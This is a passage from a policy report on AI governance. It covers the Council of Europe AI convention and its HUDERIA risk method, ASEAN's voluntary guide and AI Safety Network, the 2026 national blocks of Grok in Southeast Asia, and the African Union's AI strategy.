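| An intelligence agency filling security posts | The government may exempt it | The government may exempt it |
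| An army recruiting soldiers | Outside the treaty | Outside the treaty |

### The declarations so far

Three signatories had made declarations under the treaty by 23 October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Norway declared that it would apply the main obligations to private actors. Ukraine declared that it would take other appropriate measures instead, and that the treaty would not apply to territory under Russian occupation until Ukraine regains control of it.

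The EU will apply the treaty's main obligations to companies through the AI Act, and perhaps through other EU laws. This adds little for companies, which have to obey the Act anyway, although it looks like the strict choice. It links the treaty to the Act's timetable, so the delay to the Act's high-risk rules also delayed some of the measures the EU had promised to use to carry out the treaty.

The United States, the UK, Japan, Canada and Israel have not declared a choice. They can wait until they ratify.

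### What every party must do

A party that picks the loosest approach to companies still has duties towards people affected by its own use of AI. If a welfare office uses a system that significantly affects someone's rights, the government must ensure that the office documents the system, that the person can get enough information to contest the decision, and that they can complain to a competent authority. People should know, where appropriate, when they are dealing with an AI system. Parties must also have measures against discrimination, a risk that the EU's code moved to an optional list.

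Article 16 requires measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems, including testing before first use where appropriate. Each party must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban, though it decides for itself which uses are incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

Much of the convention's wording gives governments discretion. Parties must "adopt or maintain" measures, for example, so a government may decide that its existing laws are enough. But the only reservation the treaty allows is for federal states, on matters their regions control, so parties cannot otherwise exempt themselves from its articles.

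Each party must set up or name an independent body to oversee compliance. Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, each party must also report to the Conference of the Parties on what it has done about both public authorities and companies. The conference, made up of government representatives, can recommend interpretations of the treaty and help settle disputes, but it cannot punish anyone. It has permanent staff from the Council of Europe but no fixed meeting schedule. A party can leave the treaty on little more than three months' notice.

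### HUDERIA

The Council of Europe has also written HUDERIA, a method for assessing the risks and impacts of AI for human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments and companies can use it to meet duties like those in Article 16. The Alan Turing Institute in Britain prepared the original proposal, and the treaty's drafting committee adopted the general methodology in November 2024.

The method starts from how people will use a system, while national AI institutes' tests start from what a model can do. If a ministry wants software to flag suspected benefit fraud, its assessors begin with a context-based risk analysis. They describe the system and look for conditions that make harm more likely, such as a history of bias in fraud investigations or poorly trained staff. They then list the people and rights the system could affect and decide how much further assessment it needs. Next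 they consult the people affected, examine the potential harms in more detail, and write a plan to reduce them and offer remedies. They revisit the plan as conditions change.

Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) suggests rating each harm by four variables:

- scale, or how serious the harm is
- scope, which includes how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and how long it lasts
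- reversibility
- probability

Two governments that rated the same fraud-detection software this way could see where they differed. One might call wrongly stopping a benefit reversible because it would repay the money later. The other might answer that a family could lose its home in the meantime.

HUDERIA makes it easier to compare the reasons for risk ratings than the ratings themselves. Its risk factors include the legal environment and local history, so the same software could correctly receive different ratings in two countries. The rights at stake also vary, because each state applies the human rights treaties it has joined. Governments still decide how much risk to accept, and they are not required to use HUDERIA. They may adopt only parts of it, change the order of the steps or choose another framework.

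The method is also unfinished. It is meant to work alongside the AI Act's assessments and NIST's risk management framework, so that European and American assessments could refer to each other. But the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026) shows that the committee now in charge of the method was still discussing what "interoperability" meant in April 2026, and had only just decided to set up a working group on it. Government support is also slightly weaker than it appears. The published edition records that the Committee of Ministers "approved" the detailed guidance on risk analysis on 25 February 2026, but according to the decision of that date, in the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2026), the ministers' deputies "took note" of it.

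### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 with ten signatories, including the United States, the EU, the UK and Israel. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025 and Switzerland in March. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026. The EU signed as a bloc, and none of its 27 members has signed separately. Of the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU, all but Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey have signed.

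The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026. The European Parliament had approved ratification by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*.

The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe member states, before it enters into force. The EU counts towards the five but is not a member state, so four more signatories must ratify, including three members. If the last of them did so in December 2026, the treaty would take effect on 1 April 2027, but that seems unlikely. Moldova, Canada and Israel told the committee in April that they were working to speed up ratification, but none had finished by 23 October. North Macedonia, which signed in May, still had to analyse how the treaty fits its laws.

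No signatory had formally withdrawn by then. The United States signed under Biden, and the Trump administration has neither ratified the treaty nor declared how it would apply it to companies. The administration has little reason to withdraw the signature, since it does not bind the United States to the treaty's obligations, and Trump's opposition to "globalist regulation" makes ratification unlikely.

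### Whether the choice empties the treaty

The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, welcomed the finished draft but regretted that it "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors". CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* described this as a potentially significant loophole. The explanatory report strengthens the criticism because it allows governments to rely on voluntary or existing measures, so a government could ratify without asking anything new of companies. An American government might present the White House Accord as an appropriate measure, although the Accord has little to do with human rights.

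Defenders see the flexibility as a strength. Marija Pejčinović Burić, then the Council's secretary general, called the treaty "a strong and balanced text" (JURIST, *Council of Europe opens world’s first global AI treaty for signature*, 2024). North Macedonia's justice minister, Igor Filkov, particularly welcomed the freedom to adapt measures to each country's legal system (Meta.mk, *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*). The legal scholar Stoyanova relates the treaty's coverage of public and private actors to the setting in which governments negotiated it (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The setting matters because human rights treaties mainly bind states, which must then protect people from one another.

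The practical defence of the clause on companies is that a stricter text would have driven out the United States and perhaps others. That is probably true, but five of the eleven non-member states that helped to negotiate the treaty have signed and none has ratified, so it has not yet created obligations outside Europe. The clause can't be the only reason for the delay, because Norway volunteered for the full obligations on the first day and has not ratified either.

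The critics are right about companies, but "empty" is too strong for a treaty that fully covers public authorities, which decide on benefits, asylum and policing. The flexibility also does less harm in Europe than elsewhere, because people in the 46 member states can still take their governments to the European Court of Human Rights, even over activities that the AI treaty leaves out. Americans, Canadians and Japanese cannot, so the treaty would add the most protection in the countries that the compromise was meant to attract.

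The declarations improve on the vague wording of the AI summits because each party must state publicly how it will treat companies. They are not very durable, however. The drafters expected governments that chose other measures to develop their approach over time, presumably towards stricter rules, but a party can amend its declaration in either direction without leaving the treaty.

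## ASEAN and the African Union

The AI agreements of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the African Union (AU) impose no duties on governments, unlike the Council of Europe's treaty, which lets governments choose some of their duties. ASEAN published a voluntary guide to AI governance in 2024 and announced an AI safety network in October 2025. The AU endorsed a continental AI strategy in July 2024. No member of either body is home to a leading frontier developer, so their governments mostly judge the risks of systems that American and Chinese companies have built.

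### How ASEAN decides

ASEAN has had eleven members since Timor-Leste joined in October 2025. Its charter bases decisions on consultation and consensus and commits members not to interfere in one another's internal affairs. If ministers cannot agree, the leaders' summit may decide how to proceed. A government that thinks a neighbour's AI rules are too lax can't outvote the neighbour and, unlike an EU member, has no regional regulator to complain to.

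ASEAN governments can reach binding agreements by consensus. ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, said in Shanghai in July 2026 that members had finished negotiating a legally binding agreement on the digital economy, which they were due to sign in November (Kao 2026, *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*). He said the agreement gives particular attention to cooperation on AI. So ASEAN governments will accept binding rules on digital trade, from which each expects to gain, but they have so far kept their agreements on AI safety voluntary.

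The first of those was the 2024 ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics. Burns (2024), in *Generative AI Policy and Governance Considerations for Health Security in Southeast Asia*, lists its seven principles: transparency and explainability, fairness and equity, security and safety, a human-centric approach, privacy and data governance, accountability and integrity, and robustness and reliability. He notes that they largely match those in other international guidelines, and his main criticism is that they leave out AI's environmental costs.

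Principles this familiar are easy to accept and reveal little about what the members think. One government could install face-recognition cameras for security while its neighbour bans them to protect privacy, and both would be following the guide. Modern Diplomacy's *From Soft Law to Hard Rules* (2026) notes that the guide and its 2025 expansion on generative AI cannot override national law, and that each member adopts them as its capacities allow. ASEAN's digital ministers seem to regard this flexibility as a strength. In a joint statement, ASEAN (2026) praised a set of industry recommendations as "adaptable guidance rather than prescriptive frameworks", from which members can choose what suits them.

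### A safety network that exists mostly on paper

ASEAN's leaders agreed to create the ASEAN AI Safety Network, or ASEAN AI SAFE, at their summit in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. The declaration's opening mentions AI's "significant potential" before its risks (ASEAN, 2025). CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* describes a body that pools expertise, guides policy, spreads good practice and works with universities, companies and outside partners. Cooperation is voluntary and respects national sovereignty, and the leaders left ministers to work out how the network would operate and who would pay for it.

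Malaysia proposed the ASEAN AI Safety Network while it chaired ASEAN and will host the network's permanent secretariat. MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network* (2025), a government announcement, lists the network as one of Malaysia's "Priority Economic Deliverables" for the year.

The opening has been delayed. Two days after the summit, Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, expected the headquarters to open early in 2026, according to The Star's *Asean AI Safety Network regional HQ to be established in KL* (2025). In mid-January he confirmed that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026). In July Kao still said that the network "will be formally established within this year". He also called it the world's first regionally endorsed AI safety network, and the claim about its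 endorsement is accurate.

None of these announcements includes a budget or a number of staff, and none describes a test, a warning or a report that the network has produced. ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026), which the digital ministers adopted on 16 January, puts AI cooperation under the lead of an existing body, the Working Group on AI Governance, and names the network as a supporting mechanism. The ministers wanted the two to help members address both opportunities and risks. The activities they listed were sharing advice on AI infrastructure, exploring uses for AI and setting up sandboxes, where companies can try out products under a regulator's supervision, but did not include testing models for dangerous capabilities.

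ASEAN can run a shared technical service when its members want one. Since May 2025, all of them have been connected to an information-sharing platform run by its regional computer emergency team, which helps members respond to cyberattacks. The AI network may just need more time, so its delay is weak evidence that members don't want it, though its next hosts have other plans. The Philippines, which chaired ASEAN in 2026, prepared a leaders' declaration on AI for small businesses. Singapore, which takes over next, wants wider use of AI and freer movement of data across borders, according to *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption* (Baharudin, 2026).

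### Three governments block Grok

ASEAN's arrangements faced their first real test in January 2026, before the network had a secretariat. People had been using Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. On 9 January xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day, and Malaysia and the Philippines followed. The details in the table come from press reports at the time.

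| | Blocked | Stated grounds | Restored | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | Sexual images made without consent; a 2020 regulation forbids online services to carry banned content | 1 February | Conditional, after X set out its new safeguards in a letter; the ministry could block Grok again |
| Malaysia | 11 January | Obscene and non-consensual images; the company had answered official notices by pointing mainly to its system for user complaints | 23 January | The regulator accepted that X had added safeguards, and kept monitoring |
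| Philippines | By 16 January | Child safety | 21 January | xAI promised to remove the image-editing features that had caused concern |

On 14 January X announced stronger restrictions. Grok would no longer let any user edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and X would stop it from generating such pictures in places where they are illegal. The Southeast Asian blocks probably contributed, but British, European and Californian authorities were also pursuing the company that month, so it is unclear how much Indonesia or Malaysia influenced the decision.

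Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam were among the members that did not block Grok. They may have considered the images harmful but preferred to negotiate with the company, or lacked a law that allowed a quick block. Any disagreement among members seems to have been about the remedy.

ASEAN does not appear to have taken part. Its digital ministers happened to meet in Hanoi on 15 and 16 January, after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and as the Philippines was joining them. Neither their declaration nor their 28-paragraph joint statement mentions Grok or sexualised images. The joint statement does welcome new regional guidelines on regulating digital platforms, but these are recommendations. Ministers may well have discussed Grok privately, but the public response came from three national authorities, each of which used its own laws and accepted separate assurances from the same company.

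A voluntary network could have filled that gap without infringing on any government's sovereignty. The three governments lifted their blocks over eleven days, based on promises about the same product. After X announced its fix, one team could have written a few hundred requests for banned images in Indonesian, Malay, Filipino and English, and run them from each country. Each government would then have had the same evidence and could still have decided when to restore access. The tests would also have caught a weakness in X's promise, since a restriction that depends on local law may work in one country and fail in another.

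### The African Union's strategy

The AU has 55 members and, on paper, stronger powers than ASEAN. Under its founding act, the heads of state try for consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority if they fail to reach it. But the AU's AI strategy is no more binding than ASEAN's guide. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes the strategy as guidance that prepares for a binding instrument. The power to outvote reluctant members has therefore made no visible difference so far, perhaps because few members want strict rules and the AU would struggle to enforce them.

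The strategy sorts risks into four groups. Environmental risks include electronic waste, carbon emissions and data centres' water use. System-level risks cover bias, discrimination and data protection. Structural risks cover unemployment, intellectual property, gender equality and unequal access to AI. The fourth group, risks to African values, includes misinformation, threats to democracy and the loss of indigenous knowledge. Okolo and Raji connect the emphasis on the environment to the damage that foreign companies have done through mining in Congo and oil spills in Nigeria. American and Chinese officials have rarely mentioned such harms in their talks on AI.

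The strategy also contains commitments on safety. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams et al., 2025) reports that the eleventh of the strategy's fifteen areas of action concerns technical standards for safe and secure AI. This area calls for governments to write flexible rules for advanced systems, an annual conference on AI safety and security, and an expert group on what AI means for peace and security. The AU has since appointed the expert group.

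National governments have much left to do. Segun and colleagues cite an index that found any activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability, by governments or anyone else, in only 11 of 41 African countries. Its data run from late 2021 to late 2023, before the strategy and several national policies. But most countries have laws they could build on. Segun and colleagues count 36 with data protection laws and 39 with laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime, and Southeast Asian governments used broadly similar laws to block Grok.

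### What African governments talk about

Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, studied how African governments present AI. They collected 35 speeches, press releases and public statements issued by ten governments and the AU between 2023 and 2026, along with national AI strategies and the AU's own strategy. They count twelve national strategies in the introduction but thirteen in the method and results.

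They read every document in full and rated it by hand, because the collection was too small and varied for topic-detection software. They judged each strategy's tone, its emphasis on development, its attention to safety, and how specific it was about institutions and monitoring. They also sorted the speakers into three types. "Development Champions" talk mainly about growth, "Governance Advocates" stress regulation and ethics, and "Strategic Balancers" combine the two.

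All thirteen national strategies scored high on development. On safety, two scored high, four medium to high, one medium and six low. Nine countries appear in both halves of the study, so readers can compare their strategies with their public statements.

| | Attention to safety in the strategy | Attention to safety in public statements |
|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High |
| Nigeria | High | Medium |
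| Kenya | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Ghana and Rwanda | Medium to high | Medium |
| Ethiopia | Medium to high | Low |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium to high |
| Côte d'Ivoire and Zambia | Low | Low |
| African Union | Medium to high | Medium to high |

Four of the nine governments gave less attention to safety in speeches than in their written strategies, and only South Africa gave more. One likely reason is that a strategy needs a chapter on risk, while a minister at a technology conference is often trying to attract investors. Iluobe and Selvan warn that strategies tend to promise more than governments can carry out, so the speeches may better show what leaders care about.

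The risks that governments do mention are mostly disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and lost jobs, which Iluobe and Selvan call "proximate" risks. They found very little about what they call "structural" risks, meaning the concentration of power in a few companies or states, the weakening of democratic oversight, dependence on foreign technology, and advanced systems that pursue harmful goals. The AU uses "structural" for unemployment and unequal access, so it can truthfully claim that its strategy covers structural risks even though the strategy barely addresses the ones Iluobe and Selvan describe.

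Their conclusion that governments give these risks no attention is too strong, given their own evidence. They report that Kenya's strategy treats platform power and "data colonialism" (foreign firms' extraction of a country's data) as governance problems, and that Morocco emphasises the risks of advanced AI more than any other African country.

The ratings also deserve some caution because they are the authors' own judgements, and the paper reports no check on whether other readers would agree. The 35 statements come from eleven sources, so each speaker's rating rests on about three documents on average. The sample includes only statements mainly about AI, and some were left out because of language and translation problems. The general pattern holds despite these weaknesses, because every strategy scored high on development, but the difference between "medium" and "medium to high" for a single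 country is probably not reliable.

### A forum with a ten-year mandate

Segun and colleagues, researchers and practitioners from across Africa, proposed five measures in 2025. They called for an approach to safety based on human rights, an African AI safety institute, public education about AI, and an early-warning system for deepfakes and disinformation, with tests in more than 25 African languages. The fifth measure was an annual forum on AI safety and security that all AU members would attend.

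The AU's strategy had already called for an annual conference. The new proposal would make it a permanent forum under the AU Commission, with an initial mandate of at least ten years. The forum would publish a yearly report on risks and incidents, draft model laws, share knowledge among officials and researchers, work with bodies such as Interpol, and negotiate with technology companies on behalf of African users.

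A ten-year mandate would protect the forum from a change of AU chair or a loss of interest after its first meeting. It would not guarantee funding, and the proposal includes no cost estimate. There is no clear public sign that the AU has taken up the proposal. Iluobe and Selvan, who cite it in their 2026 study, mention no such forum, but they were studying what governments say about AI, not tracking new institutions, so they could have missed early preparations.

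### Disagreement or priority

Neither region's governments seem to have rejected the claim that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Indonesia, the Philippines, Singapore, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all endorsed the Bletchley Declaration's warning that it could be. In Shanghai, Kao said there was a consensus that AI must not surpass or replace humans. These governments give other problems more time and money, which makes sense given what their citizens complain about.

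Online fraud is a priority for ASEAN. Its digital ministers wrote of an "urgent need for collective actions" against scams in their joint statement from Hanoi. They also had a working group on the subject and published a guide to anti-scam policies. They expressed no comparable urgency about AI models.

Many African leaders worry more about missing out on AI than about AI itself. "Our slumber worries me more than AI", Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026. His remark is a risk assessment that weighs the dangers of AI against the danger of going without it. A developer in California would probably leave out the second danger, because few people there fear that the United States will have too little AI.

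Iluobe and Selvan consider the explanation that safety is a luxury, which governments will fund after hospitals and electricity. They reject it partly because disinformation, surveillance and job losses are already happening. This reply only partly works, because governments already discuss these harms, so the urgency of the harms cannot explain the paper's main finding, the silence about long-term risks. Their better argument is that dependence is already building up through contracts and infrastructure that will be costly to replace.

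It is hard to tell from public statements alone whether a government doubts a risk or is too busy to deal with it, because it may stay silent in either case. An offer of free help would be a better test. If an outside institute offered to test a widely used model in Kiswahili or Khmer at no cost, a government that merely lacked money would accept. Kenya and Singapore belong to the international network of testing institutes, while ASEAN and the AU do not. Membership suggests that at least these two countries take AI risk seriously, though they are among the best-equipped members of their regions.

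### Leverage without a frontier developer

A government that imports its AI models can block a product, attach conditions when it buys one, or switch suppliers, but it cannot inspect the developer's laboratory or order the company to delay training.

The Grok blocks show that refusing a model can work, at least when it is a consumer product with plenty of substitutes. Few Indonesians depended on Grok, so blocking it caused little disruption there. A block would be more disruptive if hospitals and ministries ran on the model. It would also do little about the most severe risks, since blocking a model in Jakarta doesn't stop a criminal abroad from using it to attack an Indonesian bank. Importing governments may give frontier risks low priority partly because they see nothing they can do about them.

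Governments in Africa and Southeast Asia also depend on decisions made elsewhere. None of them had a say in the US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline worldwide in June, or in its reversal. They can depend on foreign companies for protection too. Segun and colleagues describe how OpenAI banned the accounts of a group in Ghana that had used ChatGPT to write comments and articles aimed at influencing the presidential election. Ghana's authorities could not have seen what those users typed, so they relied on OpenAI to look for abuse and act on it.

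ASEAN has more bargaining power with AI developers than the African Union does. Burns puts the combined population of ASEAN's members and Timor-Leste at 691 million and their combined economy at $4.4 trillion, a market that a company would not want to lose. Africa has about twice the population, but Okolo and Raji put the share of its people online at 37%, against a global average of 67%. Collective negotiation, which Segun and colleagues propose, could help the AU more, because few of its members are large enough to influence a developer on their own.

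Bargaining together has problems too, because ASEAN's members would first have to agree on what to demand. Since they decide by consensus, the least concerned member could keep the demand small. Modern Diplomacy argues that a binding regional regulation would give members more leverage to prevent misuse, and it probably would, if they could agree on one with substantive requirements. In January, Indonesia acted within a day of xAI's first, inadequate fix. It could hardly have acted that quickly if it had needed ten other governments to consent.

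Competition between suppliers gives importers another kind of leverage. In Hanoi, ASEAN's ministers endorsed or welcomed digital work plans with China, Japan, South Korea, India, the United States, Russia and the EU. A country with that many partners can ask for better prices, training and data centres. Whether it can get better safeguards is less clear, because a supplier trying to win the contract may offer a model that refuses fewer requests.

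Some governments would rather have their own models. Japan's communications minister, Yoshimasa Hayashi, said that many ASEAN countries had told him they wanted AI that reflects their languages and cultures and avoids "excessive reliance on foreign systems", according to The Nation's *Japan backs ASEAN's needs-driven AI development initiative*. Japan and Cambodia agreed to cooperate on a model for Khmer. Such models would reduce dependence, but developers usually adapt an existing open-weight model rather than build one from scratch, and whoever adapts a model becomes responsible for its safeguards. ASEAN's network could test those safeguards for members that cannot afford their own institute.

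Foreign tests may also miss local problems. Iluobe and Selvan cite research which found that safety evaluations designed elsewhere do not transfer reliably to African settings, where languages, infrastructure and state capacity differ. An African government that relies on an American or British result could therefore misjudge the risk at home.

### Agreements that nobody enforces

ASEAN and the AU have avoided open quarrels about AI risk by requiring nothing of their members. Their texts still have some value. ASEAN's eleven governments, which have very different political systems, now share a vocabulary for AI governance, and the AU's 55 members have a document that treats safety as a proper subject of policy. Smaller countries can copy from either text when they write their first AI laws.

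When a product caused harm, however, the response came entirely from national law. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines could act because each had an agency that could block websites. The ASEAN guide would not have helped a member state without such an agency. The same is likely true in Africa, where the capacity of national regulators varies even more.

Stronger powers to block AI systems could also be used to silence critics. Segun and colleagues point out that many African leaders have little tolerance for opposition, and cite the Nigerian government's request for access to Twitter's systems so that it could delete posts it disliked. An authority with the power to block an image generator could also use it against a chatbot that criticises the president. Under the principle of non-interference, neighbouring governments will not object, so a regional body with power to order blocks would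 need oversight from independent courts, which some members do not have.

The evidence does not show whether voluntary arrangements change what companies or governments do. Nobody seems to have measured how many firms follow the ASEAN guide, or whether adopting it changed how members regulate. The Grok case is a single incident, involving a harm that nearly every government condemns and a company already under pressure elsewhere. Members might disagree much more over a risk like help with bioweapons, where the evidence is uncertain and the model is also useful to their universities.

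In mid-November Malaysia, the safety network's host, called for ASEAN and China to cooperate on AI governance and safeguards, according to The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026). ASEAN's digital ministers next meet in Brunei in January 2027, a year after the blocks. If Kao's timetable holds, the network should have a secretariat by then. The ministers could ask it for a common test of image generators before another generator causes the same trouble.
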